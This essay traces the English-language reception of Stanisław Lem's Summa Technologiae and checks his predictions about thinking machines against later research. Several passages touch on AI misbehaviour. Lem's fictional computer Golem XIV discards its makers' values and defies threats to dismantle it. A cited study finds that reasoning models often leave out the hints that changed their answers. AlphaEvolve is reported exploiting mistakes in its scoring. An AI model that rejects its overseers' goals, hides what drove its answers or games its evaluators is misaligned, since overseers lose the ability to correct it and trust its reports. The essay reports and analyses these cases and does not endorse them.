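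The early English-language texts contain nothing as detailed as the coordinators. Wiener sketches the same idea with his slave who manages his master, and he also mentions Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who predicted that machines would come to dominate mankind. But Wiener's examples mostly have one machine and one owner, and Good describes hardly any society around his machine. Lem describes many machines and many officials, and he asks what the officials would do. He also argues that a civilisation might be unable to manage without such machines because it has too few scientists, whereas Good only asserts that human survival depends on building one.

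### Common sources and influence

Much of the similarity between Lem and his English-speaking contemporaries comes from shared reading. Lem names Ashby and Wiener as sources. Good knew Ashby through the Ratio Club, a London dining club where scientists discussed cybernetics in the 1950s.

Lem and Good almost certainly did not influence each other. According to the note that flyingpenguin quotes, Good finished his first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. Lem wrote *Summa* in 1963 and published it in Polish in 1964, the year before Good's paper came out. Wiener's article had appeared in 1960, and Wiener died in March 1964.

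None of the four later works appears to cite *Summa*. Their authors may still have known of it, since the English translation came out a year before Bostrom's book, but their arguments have other known sources. Bostrom quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, and Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine.

Even strong resemblances can arise without influence. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, describes a striking overlap between Wiener's article and earlier discussions on the forum. The overlap would hardly have been striking if members had been building on Wiener all along. Forum members had apparently overlooked an English article in one of the world's best-known scientific journals, so it is hardly surprising that they overlooked Lem's Polish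 treatise too.

Lem revised the book after 1964, so not every passage dates from the first edition. In "Doubts and Antinomies" he cites an article from 1966 and recalls a power cut that had stopped the lifts and subway trains in Manhattan "a few years ago". This was probably the blackout of November 1965, though smaller ones hit the borough in 1959 and 1961. The passage on the coordinators may therefore date from the second edition of 1967 or later, after Wiener's last book and Good's paper. The pages on the steel mill and the ruling machine are probably older, because in them Lem discusses President Kennedy's health care proposals as current news.

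## How English readers found the book after 2013

The University of Minnesota Press published the first complete English edition of *Summa* in March 2013, 49 years after the Polish original. The translator was Joanna Zylinska, a professor of new media at Goldsmiths, University of London. The book had been available in Russian since the late 1960s and in German since the 1970s.

### Why it took 49 years

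According to Leś, Lem had placed his hopes in scientists in the English-speaking world, but they were hard to reach because the Cold War restricted scientific contacts and he belonged to no research institute. Foreign readers knew him for his fiction and treated everything else as a supplement to it. But Konior writes in *Existential Technologies* that Lem travelled to Moscow while working on *Summa*, and that scientists there, such as the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, treated him as a peer. This may help explain why the Russian edition came so early.

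Lem may also have turned away an offer himself. Leś summarises an account by the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in which Lem responded to a translation proposal by doubting, rather grandly, whether American translators could manage it. Hayles adds that he seemed to be thinking of the sums Hollywood pays for the film rights to a blockbuster, so money was probably a factor too. He does not seem to have opposed translation itself, since he had earlier told an interviewer he was very struck that nobody in the West outside Germany had dared to translate the book.

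Some Western critics read *Summa* in a third language, such as Hungarian. English readers had only fragments. Frank Prengel, a German software developer, translated the first chapter and parts of three others, including the one on intellectronics. The literary scholar Peter Swirski translated other passages. His *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (1997) includes "Thirty Years Later", Lem's 1991 article attacking Kołakowski. Swirski also edited a 2006 collection in which the biophysicist Peter Butko looked back at *Summa*. Konior reports that Butko ranked *Summa* with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and noted that Lem had been the first to treat some of their subjects thoroughly.

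English readers could therefore have learned something about intellectronics before 2013, but few seem to have tried. In September 2007 the science writer Lee Billings attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference about technologies that might make human beings obsolete. In Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), he recalls reading the fragments by Prengel and Swirski in his motel room at night. Most of Lem's subjects had come up at the conference that day. When he asked people there, very few knew the book or had heard much of Lem. The investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky both attended, though Billings does not say whether he asked them. His survey was informal, but the people he asked were likely to be interested in such a book.

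Billings also repeats Lem's remark that *Summa* "sank without a trace" when it first appeared, although in Poland Kołakowski reviewed it within months and philosophers discussed it the following year. Leś suspects that critics who say Lem's early nonfiction went unnoticed got the idea from Lem, who never thought he got enough attention.

### The first reviews

In a mailing-list message, *Announcing Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae* (2013), the translator, Zylinska, recommended the book to scholars of media and technology. She said Lem had predicted artificial intelligence, bionics, the theory of search engines, virtual reality and nanotechnology. Two months later, *New Scientist* reviewed the book. Jarzębski, in *Forgotten Masterwork*, a note on Lem's official website, quotes the reviewer's amazement at "how much Lem got right or even predicted". The reviewer's examples were Zylinska's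 five plus the technological singularity, so the review may have drawn on the publisher's description.

The singularity is the most doubtful item on the list. Billings describes it as an event in which accelerating progress leads people to create superior artificial minds, whose explosion of further inventions then transforms the world. Lem expected the growth of science to slow within a lifetime, and his chapter on intellectronics opens by arguing that science would soon run out of people to do the work. The machines in *Summa* also do not design better machines. But Lem did hope that intelligence amplifiers or information farming would get science growing again, so the label has some basis. Gizmodo handled it more carefully, crediting Lem with his "own grim, sober concept" of a singularity.

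Other reviewers were more interested in Lem's method or his place in literature. David Auerbach, in *Devourer of Encyclopedias*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, called *Summa* the cornerstone of Lem's work and thought it far ahead of most science fiction of its time. *The Art of Conjecturing*, in The New Inquiry, explained how information theory had let Lem compare living things with machines, since biological and technological evolution both pass on messages imperfectly over time. Although Finn Brunton was writing for a journal of information science, he began his 2014 review by sorting science fiction into stories about tools and stories about ideas.

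Zylinska herself was mainly interested in evolution. In *Evolution is not all that*, a post on the publisher's blog, Zylinska (2013) observed that Lem does not mourn the changes technology will bring to human beings. He regards the human being as temporary and its unity as partly a fiction. She added that people may still have a unique responsibility while they exist.

Billings did more than most to connect Lem with the worries of Silicon Valley. He finds a paradox in *Summa*, that people can keep control of their fate only by handing over their agency to far more powerful minds that they cannot fully understand. This fits the coordinators at the end of Lem's chapter, whose advice people learn to follow after some painful lessons. But Lem also called government by machine undesirable, and he thought information farming, which needs no minds, might do more for science than an amplifier could.

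According to Billings, Lem's great weakness is his faith that people will plunge heroically into a future in which they cease to be human. As evidence he quotes *Golem XIV*, in which a military computer that has made itself conscious lectures people about their species. Billings admits that it is risky to treat a character's words as the author's. The risk is considerable here, because Lem gave Golem powers of self-improvement that no machine in *Summa* has.

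### Four essays in a science-fiction journal

In November 2013 the journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed four essays on the translation, which its *Article Abstracts* (2013) summarises. In one of them, Hayles thinks that *Summa* matters today mostly for the ideas nobody has taken up seriously, and for what it reveals about *The Cyberiad*, Lem's comic tales of robot inventors, published a year later. Lem wanted *Summa* to earn him the respect of scientists abroad, and she suggests that the strain made his prose stiff, whereas *The Cyberiad* is full of puns and invented words. She calls the two books mirror texts because ideas that Lem dismisses in *Summa* as too much like science fiction return in the tales as satire.

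Lem compares technology with biological evolution but never settles how close the likeness is. David Wittenberg considers this indecision a strength, perhaps even the philosophical core of the book. He finds several narrators in it who disagree, and in a passage that Leś quotes, he compares them to the bickering accidental duplicates of Ijon Tichy, the space traveller in Lem's *Star Diaries*. This generous reading of the inconsistencies suits a long meditation on evolution. It helps less with Lem's conflicting remarks on whether a black box has an algorithm, because a factory owner who relied on such a machine would want to know which remark was right.

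Paweł Frelik is the most critical of the four. He argues that a complete lack of attention to society, economics and politics severely compromises *Summa*, and finds this odd because Lem is usually alert to politics in his other books. "Complete" is too strong for the chapter on intellectronics, where Lem discusses unemployment, competition between steel mills and a board of owners who would never accept nationalisation. The criticism fits his discussion of the intelligence amplifier better, because he says a good deal about what such a machine might do for science but very little about who would pay for it or own it.

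In the fourth essay, Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who had interviewed Lem in the 1980s, follows the themes of *Summa* into the novels. In *Golem XIV*, the computer speaks for the triumph of technological evolution and benefits from it. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), a mathematician named Hogarth works on a message from the stars and reaches the limits of human understanding.

None of the four summaries mentions the intelligence amplifier or the machine that governs a country, so the first academic discussion of the English edition, which was by literary scholars, did little to make intellectronics better known.

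### Did philosophers of technology take it up?

Leś argued in 2015 that English readers, like the Polish philosophers before them, did not give Lem the discussion he had hoped for. They welcomed the translation warmly, but Leś saw nostalgia in their enthusiasm and called it "retrofuturist", since they admired Lem for foreseeing things they already had. Leś also thought that contemporary philosophy of science still left Lem out, and that Lem owed his international reputation to his fiction.

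Leś's examples include two American books from the 1990s. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) treats nature as both a machine and a designer worth imitating, much as Lem does. Kelly never mentions *Summa* and mentions Lem only once. He retells from memory a story about a scientist who keeps artificial worlds in boxes, then immediately says that the Bible had anticipated it by millennia. Lem called George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, which appeared a few years later, decent work but complained that Dyson had published it thirty years after him. Leś replies that Dyson was developing an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, so by the same reasoning Butler was a century ahead of Lem.

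Both books came out long before the translation, so they cannot show how English-speaking philosophers would respond once they could read *Summa*. Leś was also writing only two years after the translation appeared, which gave philosophers little time to take up a difficult book. Swirski published a study of Lem as a philosopher the same year. A review of it in *Philosophy in Review*, "Stanislaw Lem, Philosopher of the Future" (2016), praised Swirski for revealing the depths of Lem's "prophetic insight". The study had at least received attention from a philosophy journal, but Swirski had been writing about Lem for many years, and the praise was again for prophecy.

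### Machine learning as a reason to read Lem

By the 2020s many people had used systems that learn from data and that nobody can fully explain, so Lem's black boxes needed little introduction. In Big Think, Bogna Konior recommends *Summa* as a way to "step back from the AI maelstrom".

Polak and Krzanowski make some of the largest claims for Lem. They say he foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts, and they list the internet, robotics, artificial intelligence and superintelligence among his predictions. They also credit him with a new approach, "philosophy in technology", which examines the assumptions that engineers rely on, usually without stating them, rather than looking at machines from outside as the philosophy *of* technology does. The moral choice hidden in the design of Lem's steel mill is an example.

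The case that Lem foresaw superintelligence is weaker, partly because it relies on *The Cyberiad*. Polak and Krzanowski read "Trurl's Machine" as a warning that superintelligent systems will have their own logic and goals, but the machine in that story is extremely stupid. It insists that two and two make seven, and it chases the inventors who try to correct it. The story is a good warning about powerful machines, but it doesn't show what greater intelligence would add to the danger.

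Polak and Krzanowski also say that Lem's visions are more specific than those of Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Ray Kurzweil and Stephen Hawking, and that today's technocrats foresee only progress and boundless benefits. But in a footnote they cite Musk, Gates and Hawking as publicly concerned about the risks of AI, and remark that Lem was saying the same sixty years ago. The comparison on detail is fair for the tooth medicine or the coordinators, which Lem describes step by step, whereas public statements of concern seldom explain how the harm would come about.

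Konior teaches at New York University Shanghai, where she co-directs a research centre on AI and culture. She distinguishes functional technologies from existential ones. People use functional technologies, such as medicines, weapons and power stations, to help or harm one another. Existential technologies change what people are or how they know the world, and her main example is language. She takes this distinction from a passing remark of Lem's, that people have not yet grown in stature and only their capacity for good and evil has increased. She says he never returns to this thought, so the theory is mostly her own.

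Konior's reading of the "gnostic machine", Lem's name for a machine that creates scientific theories, bears more directly on intellectronics. She suggests that such machines arguably already exist as deep-learning systems whose workings nobody can interpret. She mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold automated part of science without a person working out each answer. Lem's gnostic machine would produce a theory too complicated for people to grasp, but AlphaFold produces a shape, which a biologist can look at and compare with an experiment. Biologists cannot follow how the program arrived at that shape, which makes it a good example of Lem's black box. It has not produced a general theory of protein folding, which would be the purpose of a gnostic machine.

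Konior also uses Lem to argue against a contemporary philosopher, William MacAskill. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks people to act for the benefit of generations in the very distant future. Konior answers, with Lem, that morality changes over time and that people do not control the consequences of their inventions. This objection works better against plans for the next 500 million years than against plans for the next fifty years. Still, Leś says Lem had hoped his book would start this kind of argument.

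The translation only partly explains this second wave. Konior's essay and Polak and Krzanowski's both reached English readers, but their writers did not need an English edition. Konior comments on Lem's choice of a Polish verb, and her quotations do not follow Zylinska's wording. Polak and Krzanowski work in Kraków. Recommendations among people already interested in such books have probably helped too. 421's *Summa Technologiae by Stanislaw Lem* reports that its writer found the book through a tweet by Bratton, presumably the theorist Benjamin Bratton, who directs Antikythera, the programme that published Konior's essay.

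### Did Lem inspire AI researchers?

The Polish journalist Wojciech Orliński goes further than any of these readers. In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata*, published in the weekly *Polityka* on 29 September (Orliński 2026), he concludes that one can safely assume Lem inspired researchers' warnings that AI might kill everyone. He says people find the warnings hard to believe because the researchers avoid explaining how it would happen, whereas Lem described it long ago. He also points out that Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and that two leading researchers, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, are Polish.

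Neither fact is evidence of that. Many people in Silicon Valley may have enjoyed *Solaris* without taking any view about AI from it, and being Polish does not show where a researcher's fears came from. In InoSMI's Russian translation, *Он убьет нас всех* (2026), the warnings are only "partly" inspired by Lem. Warnings of this kind also have named English sources. Russell quotes Wiener, and Bostrom quotes Good.

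Orliński's example is *Golem XIV*, whose lectures take place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2026. He retells how the US army builds the computer's predecessors to command troops. Because seconds can decide a battle, the army stops passing the machine's advice through a human officer. The story is a plausible account of how people might give up control, and it is closer to Wiener's worry about speed than to anything in Lem's chapter on intellectronics. Even if Zaremba or Pachocki had learned something from *Golem XIV*, that would not mean that either had read *Summa*.

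The direct evidence suggests that Lem did not influence AI research. Billings found very few people at the 2007 summit who knew the book, Kelly remembered one short story, and none of the four later works on superintelligence and control appears to cite *Summa*. To show that he did have an influence, someone would have to find a researcher who says so or a paper that relies on him.

Historians of the subject could still include Lem as someone who had the ideas early. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives a chronology of how the concept of superintelligence emerged and spread between 1863 and August 2015. It begins with Butler's essay and continues with Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Wiener in 1961, Good in 1965, and then the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted a technological singularity in 1993. It omits Lem, although *Summa*, published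 in 1964, would fit between Wiener and Good. Pueyo's source for Wiener is the second edition of *Cybernetics*, which Lem had read and discussed.

Lem's absence is reasonable if the table records how the concept spread, because he seems to have had no part in that. It is harder to justify if the table records how the concept emerged, since it includes Butler's essay and Lem's chapter is much more detailed. Every source Pueyo lists for the table is in English, and *Summa* was not available in English until 2013. But this is one table in the supplement to a paper on economics, so it is weak evidence of how other historians treat him.

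## How the programme has fared

Lem kept revising his ideas about thinking machines for more than thirty years after *Summa*, partly in fiction, where he could write in the voice of an intelligence amplifier.

### *Golem XIV*

*Golem XIV* is a set of fictional documents about a superintelligent computer. It contains a foreword dated 2027 on the computer's history, a memo of advice for people about to talk to it, and two lectures by the computer. Lem published the text through the first lecture in 1973 and completed the book in 1981. The full text appeared in English in 1985, in *Imaginary Magnitude*.

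Early in the story's twenty-first century, American engineers stop designing military computers and let them evolve, a method known as the "invisible evolution of reason". The computers then need an education. Brown quotes the foreword on the values the military tried to instil, such as the national interest, the principles of the US Constitution and obedience to the President. But Golem XIV tells a group of military experts that it has no interest in American supremacy, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it.

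Lem had written in the chapter on intellectronics that nobody could seriously consider running a second evolution, because it would take hundreds of thousands of years. But in *Golem XIV* the evolution happens inside computers and takes a few decades at most.

Golem also raises its own intelligence. In *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, Borkowski finds in the book an unlimited potential for growth, but along a path like a labyrinth. Golem explains that there are gaps between levels of intelligence, and that a mind cannot see across a gap before it tries to cross, so every ascent is a gamble. Golem pauses its ascent because it would otherwise lose the ability to talk to people, and later it falls silent without explanation. Good's intelligence explosion has no such gaps. Lem gives no evidence for them, but if they exist, nobody could predict machine intelligence by extrapolating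 from past growth.

The most important change concerns values. In 1964 Lem thought that designers would choose a machine's axioms, and that the machine would do harm by following them without regard for anything else. Golem examines its axioms and discards them because it finds the military's aims inconsistent. Brown says that it "refuses to be aligned", where "aligned" is the current term for having the goals a machine's makers intended. But a machine that rejects its values for being inconsistent must already value consistency, so it still has an axiom that its makers gave it, or let it acquire, without specifying it.

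Lem kept his view that such machines would have no human ambitions. According to the foreword, Golem has no character of its own and no interest in power, and the only trait it shares with people is intense curiosity. This is meant to be reassuring, since a machine that wants nothing from people has no reason to conquer them. It is less reassuring if Bostrom's argument is right, because a curious machine also needs electricity and equipment, and could learn more with more of both.

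Golem would also have been no help with the problem that first led Lem to intelligence amplifiers, because it has no interest in applied science. The army wanted a strategist, but Golem lectures on philosophy instead. In 1964 Lem had treated superior intelligence as something people could use once they had built it.

### Looking back after twenty and thirty years

Lem wrote an afterword called "Twenty Years Later" for the Polish edition of *Summa* published in Lublin in 1984. Majewski notes that the English translation leaves it out. Polak and Krzanowski mention an earlier retrospective paper, "*Summa Technologiae* after 16 Years", that Lem gave to a circle of philosophers and scientists in Kraków.

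In an undated comment on his official website, Lem says that he wrote about what could happen, not what would. In the 1990s he was less modest. He published a series of essays in the Polish *PC Magazine* and collected them in *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Secret of the Chinese Room", 1996) and *Bomba megabitowa* ("The Megabit Bomb", 1999). Smuszkiewicz (2006), in *Droga do cyberpunku*, quotes the opening of *Bomba megabitowa*, where Lem says that by an unhappy and bizarre twist of fate most of what he had fantasised about was hardening into reality. Elsewhere in *Bomba megabitowa*, Lem claims more cautiously that people can foresee conceptual trends but not particular facts.

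Smuszkiewicz finds the essays much less optimistic than *Summa*. In 1964 the megabyte bomb meant a shortage of scientists, and Lem looked for machines that would relieve it. By the 1990s the internet gave everyone access to an enormous amount of unsorted information. Majewski thinks this must have disappointed Lem, who had hoped for systems that would select information and turn it into knowledge. In one of his columns, Lem proposed a law that nobody reads, those who read don't understand, and those who understand forget at once.

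Lem also became more worried about machines acting without people. In *Summa* he had dismissed the revolt of the machines as a modern satanic legend. In the later essay "Pod klątwą prewidyzmu" he discusses self-replicating programs inside computers, whose evolution might become too fast for people to keep up with or intervene in. Copying and selection would be enough to drive it, without any revolt.

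Lem did not withdraw his claim that machines could think. The American philosopher John Searle had attacked this idea in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the instructions to pass out correct answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, understands nothing either. According to Majewski, Lem rejected this argument in the title essay of the 1996 collection.

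Lem had described a similar device in 1964, a gigantic gramophone with a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) recorded answers, enough for every possible question. It understands nothing, and it fails as soon as somebody refers back to an earlier question. Taking the previous question into account would require 10²⁸ recordings, and taking the previous two into account would require 10⁴². The designer therefore has to replace recordings with ways of working out an answer. He teaches the machine to recognise the same question in different words, then to draw conclusions, and ends up with an ordinary intelligent machine. Lem thinks nobody can say which improvement made it conscious, just as nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald.

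The gramophone example shows that no store of ready-made answers could sustain a long conversation. It does not refute Searle, because his instructions could be arbitrarily elaborate. But Lem's programme doesn't depend on refuting him. An intelligence amplifier has to produce results, and a machine that found a new source of energy would be just as useful if it didn't understand what energy was.

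### Did computers take another path?

Majewski judges that the chapter on intellectronics "stood the test of time the least" of all the chapters in *Summa*, because computers developed in a completely different direction. *Solaris One* (2024), a blog post by a literary researcher, argues more specifically that Lem was too optimistic about artificial intelligence and failed to foresee how much computers would be used for keeping records. For decades this was plainly true. Offices bought computers to store accounts and type letters, and no one expected these systems to become more intelligent than the clerks who used them.

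Majewski's book first came out in Polish in 2007, when this was still a fair description. He takes his definition of artificial intelligence from a 1996 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also writes that modern computers and smartphones, though not intelligence amplifiers, are nearly what Lem meant by black boxes, since only experts understand them. But Lem was contrasting black boxes with devices that experts understand.

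Devices that not even their designers could explain became common only after 2012, when **deep learning** began to outperform older methods at recognising images. A deep-learning system is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of these connections. During training it predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the strength of every connection slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can write fluent prose. Yudkowsky and Soares call this process "growing" a system.

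Brown thinks Lem anticipated this revolution. He quotes a passage from *Summa* in which Lem prefers a device that works "more or less" well, or "so so", to one that decides by strict logic what is true. He also finds Lem's interest in perceptrons astounding for 1964. Polak and Krzanowski say more generally that engineers have mostly realised Lem's forecasts, or have at least shown them to be feasible.

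Brown's praise is somewhat overstated, because Lem was choosing among existing machines. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron in 1958. It was still a good choice at a time when many researchers expected more from explicit rules. But Lem had hoped for living cells and chemical solutions, and did not foresee that such networks would run on ordinary digital computers.

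Majewski was therefore right about the equipment, but learning machines have made his judgement of the chapter as a whole out of date. It is easier to decide how much they have done for Lem's programme by taking its main claims one at a time.

### Fewer discoveries per scientist

Lem predicted that each scientist would discover less and less, and that science would then run out of recruits. The best-known test of the first prediction is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They start from the equation

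rate of growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity falls when growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises. Bloom and his colleagues' clearest example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity across the American economy had halved every 13 years since the 1930s.

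Lem's figures imply that discoveries per scientist halve every fifteen years. This is close to the figure from Bloom and his colleagues, but they measure percentage growth per researcher, whereas Lem counted discoveries. In Lem's account, discoveries grow at a steady percentage while the number of scientists doubles every ten years, so productivity as Bloom's team measures it would halve every ten years. That is faster than Bloom's team found, so Lem was somewhat too pessimistic.

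Teresa Fort and colleagues later disputed the explanation in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms and their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, that the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable, and that growth had weakened for reasons unconnected with patenting. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, because a firm can file several for one idea, but the result is a reason not to treat slow economic growth as proof that science is failing.

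Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure discovery more directly in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on, and they found a steep decline in disruption since 1945. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline came largely from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest disruption score, and missing references are more common in older records.

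The shortage of recruits that Lem predicted has less support. UNESCO's *Science Report* (2021) counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. If there were a million in 1964, their number doubled roughly every 17 years, while Lem's ten-year doubling would have produced about 42 million. Growth slowed, as he predicted, but only about one person in 860 was a researcher in 2018. The world had not run out of people to train, and the limit was more probably the money to pay them.

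**The information barrier is partly confirmed.** Much of the evidence suggests that output per researcher has fallen, at a rate not far from Lem's. Science has not run out of people to recruit, and Lem expected the resulting crisis about a hundred years after he wrote.

### Reading the black box

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, examined the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a simplified substitute whose components often correspond to recognisable ideas, then traced which components affected which others.

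One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found components for Texas that became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with components for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, rather than replaying a stored answer like Lem's gramophone.

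To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of components to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Lem would have recognised this from Tichomirov's chess players, who could not report the eye movements that preceded their ideas.

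The method has serious limits. Lindsey and his colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. At that speed, nobody could check an agent that worked on a problem all night. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a popular tool for separating a network's activity into concepts did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

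Another possibility is to read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, which Lem did not expect of a black box. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could trust this reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out what determined the answer.

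Lem was right that people would build and rely on machines they could not explain, and this is his clearest success. His stronger claim, that no one *can* know how such a machine works, is wrong for the parts researchers have already explained. Wiener's version, that the explanation may come too late to be useful, fits the evidence better.

### Breeding programs and proofs

Lem's most unusual proposal was information farming, in which knowledge would grow by artificial evolution without a brain to work it out. He based it on his admiration for the genetic code, which had produced working eyes and wings without any theory of optics or flight. Majewski looked for the nearest equivalents in quantum computers and in machines that combine electronics with living matter, but doubted that quantum computers would ever add new information to their own stores. Ordinary computers have since come closer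 to information farming than either of these.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch. A language model writes variations on a short program, a second program runs and scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Most variations are useless, but the scoring removes them.

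Researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. The game has 81 cards with four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three versions. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a set among them. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and mathematicians had found a collection of 496 without a set. FunSearch evolved a program that produced a collection of 512.

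A later system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Computers multiply such tables constantly, so even a small gain matters.

Both systems need a quick and reliable way to score each candidate, as Ashby's intelligence amplifier did. A biologist who wanted to breed a theory of ageing this way would need decades to score one generation of candidates. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring. For example, it might submit a degenerate shape that scored highly but did not solve the problem.

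They also depart from Lem's plan to do without any brain, human or electronic, because a language model generates the variations. The model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its variations are much better than random mutations. Mathematicians can read the short program that FunSearch produces, though not the model that helped to write it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is connected with the distribution of prime numbers, cannot be zero, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

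Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical mistake, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure. Mathematicians have had only a day to examine the collection, so its value is still largely unknown.

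If the proofs are correct, they will be better evidence for Lem's intelligence amplifier than for his farm, because a trained network produced them. They also recreate his librarian's problem, since experts now have 722 more manuscripts to read. **Lem's idea of information farming is partly confirmed.** Variation and selection can find new results where a computer can score the attempts, but nobody has shown that the same process can produce scientific theories without an electronic brain.

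### Machines as researchers

Lem hoped that intelligence amplifiers would surpass human scientists and restart scientific progress. Companies that build language models now measure how much of their own research the models do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect helping to rate its own work.

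OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies sell these models, which gives them a reason to describe the results favourably.

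An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle anything, but they fit Lem's distinction between choosing among known paths and guessing that a path exists. He thought Ashby's amplifier could not do the second.

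Even a large share of the work might not do much for the information barrier. Suppose machines took over 26% of all research and people moved to the remaining 74%. If science needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output would rise by at most

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times.

With research productivity halving every 13 years, this would offset less than six years of decline. If machines did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, enough to offset about 43 years. Lem had made the same objection to artificial scientists. The calculation changes if the machines also get better at research each year, as they might when they do research on AI itself.

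**The claim about artificial researchers is partly confirmed.** Machines now do a good deal of research work, and they have found results in some narrow mathematical problems that people had not. No one has shown that they surpass scientists in general. Lem also promised that they would let a civilisation "win" against the information barrier, but this is too vague to test because he never said how much faster science would have to grow, or for how long.
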